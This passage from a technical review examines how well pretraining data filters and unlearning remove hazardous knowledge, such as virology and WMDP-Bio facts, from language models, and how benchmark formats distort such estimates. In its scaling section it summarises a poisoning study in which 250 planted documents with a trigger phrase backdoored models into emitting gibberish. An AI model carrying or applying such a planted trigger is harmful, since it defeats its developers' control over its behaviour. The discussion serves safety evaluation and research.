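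But some of that knowledge came from the probe's own training on 5,600 labelled viral mutations. When the researchers ran the same procedure on an ordinary text model that had not trained on genetic sequences, Evo 2's result was 52.8% better. The text model's correlation was therefore roughly 0.10, about two-thirds of Evo 2's, so that much was available without a genome model. The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline, because ESM-2 models do relatively poorly on viral proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues note. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and say that it isn't readily exploitable.

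Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem with a probe that predicts which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds. They fitted it only to non-viral proteins, so whatever it got right about viral proteins had to come from general knowledge of folding. For the model with 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the probe's precision on them by just 2.8 percentage points.

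### Two meanings of ignorance

Researchers disagree about whether an unlearned model should be allowed such answers. The more established view takes the reference model as the standard, and *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) still calls retraining on the remaining data the "gold standard". Kim and colleagues instead put a limit on what the model reveals. For every question $x$ and every fact $k$ on the forbidden list, they want

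$$\Pr[\text{the answer reveals } k \mid x] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is some small tolerance, while the model's other abilities stay about the same.

The two standards conflict when the ideal reference would reveal $k$ with a probability $g$ greater than $\varepsilon$, because a model that matches the reference then exceeds the limit. On the direct TOFU questions, $g$ averaged almost 24%.

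Yoon and colleagues defend the first standard. They accept that a retrained model may not behave as its owners would like, but call this "orthogonal" to unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular data. A newspaper that withdraws an article has no claim on facts that an encyclopedia also reports. A method that removed those facts would damage the model, as the methods tested on DUSK did.

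Requiring a system to show less knowledge than the reference model also creates a logical problem, because an ignorant model will sometimes guess correctly. A system that answers every question and is still right less often than an ignorant model needs some information about which answers to avoid. CURE has this information because it keeps both the original model and a searchable list of the secrets. If a system reliably avoids the right answer to a yes-or-no question, it reveals that answer.

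The argument for the second standard is that a correct guess can do as much harm as a memorized fact. In one of the TOFU examples, the retain model correctly identified an author as part of the LGBTQ+ community. If the author were a real person who had kept this private, a correct guess would still expose them. Likewise, someone who wants help with a weapon gets the same help from a model that deduces a procedure as from one trained on it. This danger led Treutlein and colleagues to ask whether a model could reconstruct a censored fact from the hints left behind.

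The first standard is therefore right for claims about unlearning, copyright and the influence of particular data, and the second is right for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A safety test should set its limit by the harm a capability could do and count the capability wherever it came from, so a model that matches a dangerous reference should still fail.

In a safety test, comparing a model with a reference still helps a developer decide what to do next. If the model is over the safety limit and well above the reference, better unlearning may help. If it is over the limit but level with the reference, there is nothing left for unlearning to remove. The developer would then have to widen the forget set, as Maiwald and colleagues did by removing the viruses' relatives, or restrict who can use the model.

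### A test that separates the two sources

DUSK suggests a way to tell leakage from inference in a reference model. The tester writes two sets of target questions, one about facts that nobody could guess and another about facts that are easy to work out from permitted text. For a chess filter, the first set might cover who won particular club championships. The second might cover which piece is worth least, which a model could infer from the many political columns that call powerless people pawns. If the filter worked perfectly, the reference model should do no better than guessing on the first set but may do very well on the second.

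Asking a language model which facts are guessable is unreliable, as the judge's 95 mistakes on TOFU show. It's better to measure the guessing rate, for instance by calculating the score from always giving the most common answer. If one player won 15 of the 50 championships on the list, that score is 30%, and the questions need changing.

A low score on the first set also has to be compared with the model's memory for permitted facts. Let $s$ be the reference's score on unguessable target facts, $g$ the guessing rate and $r$ its score on equally obscure facts from a permitted subject, such as the winners of local tennis tournaments. If the model remembers leaked facts as well as permitted ones, and the guessing rate is the same for both, the share of target facts that leaked is

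$$\ell = \frac{s-g}{r-g}.$$

With $s = 3\%$, $g = 1\%$ and $r = 21\%$, the share is 10%. Even 3% is significant because the model recalls few obscure facts of any kind. The true share is probably higher, because a partly successful filter leaves fewer copies of each leaked fact, which makes the model less likely to recall it.

The test can miss a leaked document that teaches principles and contains few arbitrary details. A beginner's guide to chess might raise the score on the second set but not the first, which would look just like inference. The tester can search the corpus for statements of the second set's answers. Removing the text thought to support the inference and training another model is a more decisive check, but much more expensive. The widest protein filter was in effect a check of this kind.

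The reference can also help to distinguish the two in an unlearned model. *BLUR* (2025) further trains unlearned models on related but harmless text that does not contain the answers, such as general college biology for a test of hazardous biology. Even loosely related text brought back some of the lost knowledge, and text that overlapped more with the unlearning data brought back more. The training may have revived hidden knowledge or given the models enough background to infer the answers. Training the reference on the same text would help to show which, because a reference with no hidden knowledge can improve only by learning or inference. A larger gain in the unlearned model would suggest that the knowledge was still there.

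## Estimating how much the missed text teaches the model

If a filter misses 2% of the target text, the reference model may learn almost all of the subject or almost none of it. The same facts often appear in many places, so the missed 2% can contain much of the information in the other 98%. If 50,000 pages explain how a bishop moves in chess, the filter leaves about 1,000 of them, which is enough for the model to learn the rule. If only 20 pages name the winner of a club championship, there is about a two-in-three chance that the filter removes all of them.

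The answer depends on the shape of the learning curve. Let $K(n)$ be what a model knows after training on $n$ tokens of target text, beyond what it would know or guess anyway. If the full corpus has $N$ such tokens, the share of the knowledge that gets past the filter is

$$\frac{K(0.02\,N)}{K(N)}.$$

This share equals 2% only if every token teaches the model the same amount. In most experiments, early text teaches more than later text, so the share is higher. In some, a small amount of text teaches the model nothing.

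### Leaving some Spanish in the corpus

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed text in a setting where they knew the forget set exactly. They used a language model to translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, into Spanish. The English stories (466 million tokens) were the retain set and the Spanish ones (718 million) the forget set. They then trained models with 64 million parameters on all the English stories and whatever share of the Spanish ones an imperfect filter would have missed.

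They tested each model's loss, its average error in predicting tokens, on held-out Spanish stories. A high loss means the model knows little Spanish. The loss fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through the filter. A filter with 99% recall leaves about 7 million Spanish tokens, or 1.5% of the training text. The resulting model was better at Spanish than one trained with a perfect filter.

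Part of such a fall could be trivial. A model that has never seen Spanish assigns almost no probability to common Spanish words, and a handful of stories would correct that without teaching it much of the language. To account for this, the researchers used text in both languages to adjust each finished model's overall preference for every token. The quick fall remained.

Spanish is probably easier to learn from a small amount of text than most subjects a filter might target. Any hundred children's stories use the same grammar and many of the same words, so 1% of them is a fair sample of the rest. But a page about one chess opening teaches little about another, so the early fall should be less steep for a subject made up of separate facts.

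The same researchers also tested filtering on a real subject, using a real classifier that makes mistakes. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and, for the filtered model, removed the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier placed under biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The filtered model predicted biology articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, lowered this only from 5% to 4%, but it raised the filtered model's loss of effective compute on those neighbouring subjects from 7% to 67%.

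The 5% is an upper limit on what the model learned from the missed biology text, since a model can predict much of a biology article from general knowledge of English. Shilov and colleagues warn against being reassured by this limit, because their models were small and a large model might learn more from the few passages that escape a filter.

### Converting a loss into a number of tokens

Loss is an awkward unit because equal reductions take unequal effort. Going from 10 to 9 takes far less training than going from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore express what a model has learned as an amount of text. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus a known and rising amount of Spanish, and plotted each model's Spanish loss against that amount. This gives an exposure curve $L(n)$. For any other model of the same size with Spanish loss $\ell$, the equivalent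 exposure is

$$n_{\text{eq}} = L^{-1}(\ell),$$

the number of Spanish tokens that would have brought an ordinary model to the same loss. Where $\ell$ falls between two points on the curve, they draw a straight line between them.

In their example, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, went unrecognised. The model had trained with gradient masking, which steers target knowledge into weights that the developer later deletes, and its loss matched that of an ordinary model exposed to only 965,000 Spanish tokens. With plain filtering, every missed token counts in full, because the model trains on the missed text in the ordinary way. In this example, a plain filter that missed only 1% of the Spanish would expose the model to more than seven times those 965,000 tokens.

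The researchers did not apply the adjustment for unfamiliar words to the losses in this curve, so some of the steepness at its left-hand end may come from the model learning which Spanish words are common.

The builder of a real reference model has a further difficulty, because the curve should start from a corpus with no target text, and the filtered corpus already contains an unknown amount $m$. Chemists who measure a trace of lead in water, and have no lead-free sample to compare it with, add known amounts of lead and watch how the reading changes. The same method could work here. The builder trains several small models on the filtered corpus, adding $k$ tokens of known target text each time. If loss falls with the logarithm of the total amount, the fall caused by the addition is

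$$\Delta(k) = B \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{k}{m}\right),$$

where $B$ is an unknown constant that cancels when we compare two additions. Suppose that adding 1 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.10 and adding 10 million lowers it by 0.35. The ratio of the two falls fits $m$ of about 1 million.

A third addition would show whether the curve is logarithmic. The estimate also includes whatever the permitted text teaches about the target, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the missed text's contribution. But unlike a document count, it reflects how much a model learns from the missed passages. If they are so vague that a model learns little from them, $m$ will be smaller than their token count.

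### Making a good filter worse

Rathi and Radford started from their best token classifier for medical text and deliberately added mistakes. The classifier agreed with the labels they treated as correct on a share $a = 0.89$ of tokens. They then flipped each of its decisions with probability $r$, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. A final label is right if the classifier was right and nobody flipped its decision, or if it was wrong and a flip happened to correct it. The error rate is therefore

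$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

With $r = 0.05$, this gives

$$1 - 0.89 \times 0.95 - 0.05 \times 0.11 = 1 - 0.8455 - 0.0055 = 14.9\%.$$

The researchers trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters at each level of filter error. They measured the compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. The slowdown shrank as a power law in the error rate, so equal proportional increases in error reduce it by the same factor. An extra 3.9 percentage points of error is a 35% increase for a filter that starts at 11%, but only a 13% increase for one that starts at 30%. The same number of extra mistakes therefore reduces the slowdown more when the filter is more accurate to begin with.

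The experiment does not isolate the effect of missed text, because random flips also remove harmless tokens. A real filter's mistakes also tend to fall on particular topics or ways of writing, rather than at random. Still, the result suggests that the last few misses matter even when a filter is fairly accurate.

Rathi and Radford propose compensating for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes even slightly suspicious text. Suppose that 17% of a corpus is medical, and a low threshold removes 99% of the medical tokens along with 40% of the rest. The filter discards half the corpus, but what remains is almost free of medical text. A large enough model can learn most permitted subjects from the remaining 60% of the non-medical text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, lower thresholds brought the larger models closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and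 other text well.

The filtered models performed worse across the board at any given size. A developer might accept that, or use more compute to make up for it. It is a bigger problem in a reference model, because a low score on the target may then reflect general weakness rather than missing knowledge. Restoring the amount of harmless text in the example would require a corpus two-thirds larger than the original.

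Their data also show how much target text a document filter can leave in the corpus even when it classifies every document correctly. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, but the document classifier flagged only 18%. At least 59% of documents therefore contained some apparently medical tokens and stayed in the corpus. Some of these tokens will be false positives, but an audit that labels whole documents would count nearly all of this text as correctly kept.

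### What happens in larger models

The evidence so far suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In their largest models, Rathi and Radford found a 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal and about a 30-fold slowdown from document filtering. Both slowdowns were lower in smaller models.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend over a wider range, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, when they removed Lisp code and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They speculate that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can do just as well, and that larger models have already learned this, so more of their improvement comes from learning the subject itself. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

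These results compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. A reference model's reliability depends on its distance from the ideal reference, which trained on perfectly filtered text, and that distance could be growing at the same time. Suppose that at a small size the target losses are 3.0 for the ideal reference, 2.9 for the actual one and 2.0 for an unfiltered model, and that at a larger size they are 2.9, 2.6 and 1.5. The gap between filtered and unfiltered grows from 0.9 to 1.1, so filtering looks more effective, but leakage grows from 0.1 to 0.3. Roland and colleagues note that, as with the protein models, larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms.

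Their scaling experiment can't settle this, because they knew the source of every document and so had nearly perfect labels. They tested missing labels only at 800 million parameters. In that test, half the data had no labels, and they had to treat it as harmless. The filtered model then predicted the forbidden subjects as well as the unfiltered model did 85% of the way through its training. Half of the forbidden text apparently had much more than half the effect of all of it, though some of that effect comes from general language skill. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a filtered model reached 65% on a topic it had never seen.

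Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it, because a sufficiently capable model might work out a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Does a fixed number of documents suffice?

A small number of documents can change a model's behavior, even in a large training corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were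 not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training text.

Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters. If a corpus grows 20-fold and the target text grows in proportion, a filter with a 2% miss rate will miss 20 times as many documents. The miss rate would have to fall to 0.1% to keep that number constant.

The planted documents, however, all teach one association with a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain. When a model learns a fact about chess or virology, everything else it is learning can interfere. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) come much closer to testing how models learn facts in *Hubble*. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter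 model memorized less when the inserted text was diluted in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the amount of clean text made little difference to how well models learned their trigger.

Model size has the opposite effect. The 8-billion-parameter model remembered more than the 1-billion-parameter one at the same number of copies. To find out which effect is larger, we need to know how both depend on scale. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) estimate this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*.

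Researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and found that recall rose sharply once the biographies' share of the text passed a threshold. In one run, biographies made up 20% of the text, and a 70-million-parameter model could recall almost none of them after seeing each about 3,000 times. In other runs, a modest increase in the biographies' share took models from almost no recall to a great deal. The researchers compare the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. It uses its capacity where that reduces the overall error most, so it leaves out facts that come up too rarely.

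A larger model has more room, so it can afford rarer facts. In their experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model of size $M$ learned a biography was roughly

$$f_{\min} \propto M^{-1.15}.$$

The minimum number of appearances is this frequency multiplied by the amount of training text $D$. If $D$ grows in proportion to $M$, as in the poisoning study, then

$$n_{\min} = f_{\min}\,D \propto M^{-1.15} \times M = M^{-0.15}.$$

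Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the number of documents needed would fall by only about 37%. The poisoning result therefore seems to carry over to facts when model and corpus grow together, since the number stays nearly constant, though the specific figure of 250 does not carry over. The result fails if a developer trains the same model on more text, because the number needed then rises in proportion.

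The exponent is uncertain because it comes from invented biographies in a uniform style, and the theory behind it assumes thoroughly trained models. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship in three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency, but the slope differed between families.

If the estimate is even roughly right, a filter with constant recall leaks more as models and corpora grow together. A fact stated in ten missed documents in one corpus would appear in 200 missed documents in a similar corpus 20 times as large, while the number of documents a model needs to learn it would hardly change. This is compatible with all the scaling results above because the unfiltered model would also improve.

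### A fact with 500 source documents

Suppose 500 documents state a fact. A filter that catches 98% of such documents would leave about 10, and if its misses were independent, the number left would usually be between 4 and 16. Whether the reference model learns the fact depends on how many exposures it needs, where an exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording. An exposure differs from a pass through the corpus, as *Physics of Language Models* (2024) points out, because one pass through a large web crawl might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. *LMEnt* (2025) counts exposures as the chunks of text that contain both the subject and the answer.

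*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that each exposure to a fact slightly raises the probability the model gives it, and that some of this gain fades before the next exposure. Recall depends on the gains adding up faster than they fade. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the chance that the model recalled it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found a similar curve for invented facts in 360-million-parameter models, with accuracy rising quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelling off at around 1,000.

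A simple curve with that general shape is

$$K(n) = \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln(1{,}001)}$$

up to 1,000 exposures, and 100% after that. It measures accuracy above guessing, as a share of the highest level the model reaches. The curve is only an illustration, but it shows how differently one filter can treat common and rare facts.

| Documents stating the fact | Left at 98% recall | Knowledge without the filter | Knowledge with the filter | Share that survives |
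|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 500 | 10 | 90% | 35% | 39% |
| 50 | 1 | 57% | 10% | 18% |

On this curve, removing 98% of the documents removes only about three-fifths of the model's knowledge of the 500-document fact, and none of its knowledge of very widely covered facts. A tester who asks only about obscure details would see low scores and could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the basics too.

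For a large model, 39% may be too low. In the *Hubble* experiments, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name, so a model can memorize a detail and still fail to recall it from a less complete prompt. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the tests. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and larger models can recall rarer facts.

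How much the wording varies across the ten documents also matters. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, the 8-billion-parameter model became better at answering from the name alone, at least for the biographies it saw most often. Ten independent web pages would also differ in wording.

For a small model, or one trained on a lot of text, 39% may be far too high. If ten documents put the fact below Gu and colleagues' threshold, the model learns nothing from them. The best estimate for the 500-document fact therefore ranges from no recall to fairly reliable recall, and only a test on a model of the right size can narrow that range. The builder could plant invented facts in the filtered corpus, ten times each, and see how many the model recalls.

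Even the figure of ten assumes that the filter's recall is the same for every fact. Suppose the target consists of 10,000 facts, each with 500 documents, and the filter's overall recall is 98%. If the misses are spread evenly, ten documents remain for each fact, and a model with a high threshold learns none of the facts. If the misses are all in one branch of the subject, all 500 documents could remain for each of 200 facts and none for the rest. The model would then learn those 200 facts about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

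An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of them. When the researchers discarded three-quarters of the biographies, so that the model saw each remaining one more often, accuracy over the whole set rose to 23.5%. The model had evidently learned nearly all of the remaining quarter. An auditor should therefore count the remaining documents for each fact on a list, since the average recall can hide a few facts for which the filter removed few documents.

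When the model sees the missed text during training also matters. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted their texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion model had not retained them. Inserting them only in the last quarter made it retain more than spreading them throughout. Early leakage can still do harm, though. Rathi and Radford found that leaving the corpus unfiltered for the first 40% of training made filtering about ten times less effective, presumably because a model retains more from a whole subject than from a few isolated passages. But a given number of missed documents probably teaches the model most in the final phase. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, that phase also had the largest share of scientific text, so an auditor who can label only a few documents should take a good part of them from it.

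## Testing what the finished reference model still knows

Once a reference model is trained, its builder can test its knowledge directly by asking it questions, instead of estimating what it might have learned from text the filter missed. The amount of target knowledge found depends heavily on the format of the questions. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, one reasonable test indicates that filtering left half of the knowledge, while another indicates that it left none.

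### Half of the knowledge, or none

O'Brien and colleagues used two main filters, a keyword rule alone and the same rule followed by a classifier with a threshold of 0.0105. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with every combination of these filters across the long pretraining phase and the short annealing phase. They then scored each model on two versions of WMDP-Bio. One is a subset of the multiple-choice questions that excludes the easiest to guess. The other uses cloze scoring, which leaves the answer choices out of the prompt. Blind guessing should score about 25% on both.

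| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hardened multiple choice | Above-chance share left | Cloze | Above-chance share left |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 42.97% | 100% | 36.34% | 100% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 58% | 24.44% | 0% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 16% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 57% | 25.74% | 7% |
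| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 65% | 25.19% | 2% |

The share left compares how far the filtered and unfiltered models score above chance. For the strictest filter, which uses the keyword rule throughout, it is

$$\frac{35.37-25}{42.97-25} = \frac{10.37}{17.97} \approx 58\%$$

on the multiple-choice test. On the cloze test the same model scores slightly below chance, so nothing is left.

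These percentages are approximate. The hardened subset has 868 questions and the cloze version has 1,076, so each filtered model's score has a 95% margin of error of about three points. The 58% could be from 40% to 75%, and the zero could be as much as 18%. The released set has only one model per combination, and the paper's figures for the unfiltered model vary between 42.97% and 43.55%. But none of this is enough to explain the disagreement between the two tests.

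### Answering without the question

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of 1,273 questions, which is higher than the 39.91% their keyword-filtered model scored on the same set.

To find the questions with such clues, the researchers showed three larger models only the answer choices. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. The researchers included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends before the test's release, so it was unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models answered 405 questions correctly, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The researchers removed these questions to make the hardened subset.

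The hardened subset still contains some clues. Without seeing the questions, the three models together gave 1,988 correct answers, 1,215 of them to the removed questions. The other 773 were among their 2,604 answers on the hardened subset, a rate of 29.7%. Nearly five of the filtered model's ten points above chance could therefore come from the answer choices alone, if a 6.9-billion-parameter model can use such clues as well as a much larger one, which seems a generous assumption.

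Knowledge of the subject can also be a shortcut, because sometimes only one of the choices is true. Suppose the four choices are "a bishop can jump over other pieces", "a rook moves diagonally", "a pawn can move backwards" and "a knight can jump over other pieces". Anyone who plays chess can pick the last one without seeing the question. The scores suggest that WMDP-Bio contains many questions like this.

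| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | Hardened subset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Keyword rule throughout | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Keyword rule, with the classifier added in annealing | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The strictest filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than nine on the hardened ones. A trick such as choosing the longest answer should still work after filtering, so the unfiltered model was probably using a good deal of target knowledge on the shortcut questions. Leaving those questions out makes the test harder to pass with tricks, but also discards some of the questions on which filtering makes the most difference.

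### What cloze scoring changes

In the ordinary format, the prompt contains the question and four labelled choices, and the model picks a label. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two formats on 22 language models, calls this symbol-based evaluation. In the cloze format the prompt contains only the question, and a program works out how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation. Long answers have low total probabilities because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore take an average over the tokens. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ with $|a|$ tokens, the score is

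$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Some questions make no sense without the list, for instance those with "all of the above" among the choices. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find these and excluded 197 of them.

Unfiltered models also find cloze scoring harder. All six of the other open models that O'Brien and colleagues tested scored lower on it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 64.63% on the hardened subset to 46.28% on the cloze version. A model can evidently know a fair amount about the subject and still get fewer than half of the cloze questions right, so a cloze score near chance doesn't prove ignorance. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored about the same as O'Brien's unfiltered model on the cloze version (36.15%) but nine points higher on the hardened subset, so the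 multiple-choice score must also depend on something else, such as skill at comparing the options.

The difficulty of the cloze test doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In the unfiltered model, 17.97 points above chance on multiple choice go with 11.34 on cloze. If the filtered model's 10.37 points came from the same mixture of knowledge and skill, its cloze score should have been about

$$25 + 10.37 \times \frac{11.34}{17.97} \approx 31.5\%.$$

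It was 24.44%. The two question sets overlap without being identical, so this is a rough prediction, but it misses by seven points.

A multiple-choice score of 35.37% can arise in different ways. The model might have learned the answers to 14% of the questions and guessed the rest. Or it might have learned none of the answers but ruled out two of the four choices on 41% of the questions. General biology knowledge is probably enough to rule out many of those choices. The model cannot compare the choices under cloze scoring, so its low cloze score makes elimination the more likely explanation.

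Two other experiments by O'Brien and colleagues fit this explanation. In one, they searched for a disturbance to the model's internal activity that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly. The disturbance worked surprisingly well on new multiple-choice questions but not on cloze ones, and they suspect it brought out general tricks for taking multiple-choice tests.

In the other experiment, they applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes target text, to the model trained with the classifier applied only during annealing. Its multiple-choice score fell from 33.99% to 25.46%, while its cloze score stayed at 26.77%. Judging by its cloze score, the model already knew few of the target facts, so circuit breaking seems to have disrupted its handling of biology questions in general. The lower multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence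 that the model lost knowledge.

If elimination with permitted biology explains most of the 35%, the score doesn't indicate a flaw in the reference model, since an ideal reference model would rule out the same options. The cloze result is more relevant to leakage, while the multiple-choice result is more useful for estimating what a model of this size would be expected to score without the filtered knowledge.

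### Practice with the test format

A filter could also lower a model's score by removing exam-style text, leaving a model that has the knowledge but handles the format badly. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training portion of MMLU, a general test of academic subjects. They first ran their keyword filter on those documents so that the models would not learn the target knowledge from them.

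| Model | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 |
| Keyword rule, with the classifier added in annealing | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 |

Both models improved by about two points on the hardened subset, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score. The researchers think the gains were small because the models had already practiced the format. The annealing text included 8.43 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of instructions and exercises with many multiple-choice questions.

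This control explains why the filtered model scores below the unfiltered one, but not why it scores above chance. Earlier checkpoints are more useful for explaining the above-chance score. Before annealing, the unfiltered model scored 38.25% on the hardened subset and 36.06% on the cloze version, according to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the public description of the released models. Annealing raised the first score by 4.7 points and the second by only 0.3, although about 30% of the annealing text was academic. Much of the gain was probably in skill at answering multiple-choice questions, which a builder who looked only at the finished model's multiple-choice score would mistake for knowledge of biology.

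Practice with the question format can matter far more for models that have never seen it. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions before testing them. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%. Without that practice, an unfiltered model could have scored as low as a filtered one.

### Strict and lax filters

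If most of the remaining score came from missed text, a filter that misses more should leave a higher score. The classifier let nearly half of the annealing documents that matched the keyword list back into the training text. Yet the model trained on data filtered by the classifier throughout scored 35.25% on multiple choice, against 35.37% for the model whose data was filtered by the keyword rule throughout. On cloze, the classifier model scored 1.3 points higher, a difference well within sampling error.

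The model therefore seems to have learned very little from the documents that this classifier released. This result doesn't cover documents that the keyword list never flagged, because all four filtered models could train on those. Their similar scores could come from inferred knowledge or from leakage that all the filters share.

The scores also don't show in which phase strict filtering matters more. The two models that used the keyword rule in annealing scored on average 1.4 points lower on cloze than the two that used the classifier, but 1.4 points higher on multiple choice. Reliably detecting a one-point difference between two models would take more than 17,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if the models tend to miss the same ones.

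A much laxer filter did make a visible difference. EleutherAI also gives scores for a model whose classifier had a threshold of 0.5.

| Filter in both phases | Hardened multiple choice | Above-chance share left | Cloze | Above-chance share left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keywords | 35.37% | 58% | 24.44% | 0% |
| Keywords and classifier, threshold 0.0105 | 35.25% | 57% | 25.74% | 7% |
| Keywords and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 38.02% | 72% | 29.37% | 39% |

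The model trained with the most lenient filter scores almost five points higher on the cloze test than the one trained with the strictest filter, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. It probably learned something from target documents that the classifier let through. Even so, this filter eliminated about 60% of the above-chance cloze score by removing less than 1% of the pretraining documents and 2% of the annealing documents. It eliminated only 28% of the above-chance multiple-choice score.

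Cloze scoring is better than multiple-choice scoring for comparing how much different filters leak, because a large part of the multiple-choice score hardly changed when the filter became stricter. That part could come from eliminating wrong answers, leftover clues or knowledge from documents that every version of the filter missed, and these scores alone can't separate these causes.

### Ignorance or general weakness

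A low target score means little if filtering has damaged the whole model. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.92% and the four main filtered models scored between 43.16% and 44.82%. These small overall losses could hide a larger one in biology, because O'Brien and colleagues class only four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biology. If the subjects had equal weight, a ten-point loss in all four would lower the total by only 0.7 points. A test for over-removal should therefore report neighbouring subjects separately, as the researchers did in their main comparison with a separate score for high-school and college biology.

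Averages over several general tests can also mislead in the other direction, by making filtering appear to help. The model filtered with the keyword rule in pretraining and the classifier in annealing averaged 57.88% on four such tests, compared with 56.05% for the unfiltered model. Almost all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63.03% to 47.08% during annealing, so scores on this test can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with the filter.

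O'Brien and colleagues also ran a check that separates missing facts from poor comprehension. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of target papers, and the models answered them with and without the abstract in front of them. With it, the filtered models did well, as the unfiltered one did. They could evidently understand the material and use it once they had it. For a reference model this is a good result, because its failures without the abstract are then more likely to reflect missing knowledge. (For anyone relying on filtering as a safeguard it is bad news, since a search tool could supply the same text.)

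### Other filtered models

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models and tested them on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the larger test to which WMDP-Bio belongs. At the threshold they highlight, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance, so two-thirds of the above-chance score remained:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 67\%.$$

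This figure is hard to compare with O'Brien's 58%, though it looks worse. Chen and colleagues' filter covered more than biology, and their unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. They also don't report removing questions that can be answered through shortcuts. If the filtered model kept some skill at guessing, it would account for a larger share of 8.7 points than of O'Brien's 18. A cloze test might have shown a much bigger effect.

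Rathi and Radford's filtered models came closer to complete ignorance, in a different subject and at a smaller size. They filtered out medicine and tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on both and showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects, though token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology. Cloze scoring gave similar results. The researchers also tried these tests on smaller models, but couldn't judge the filtering from the scores because even the unfiltered models were too weak.

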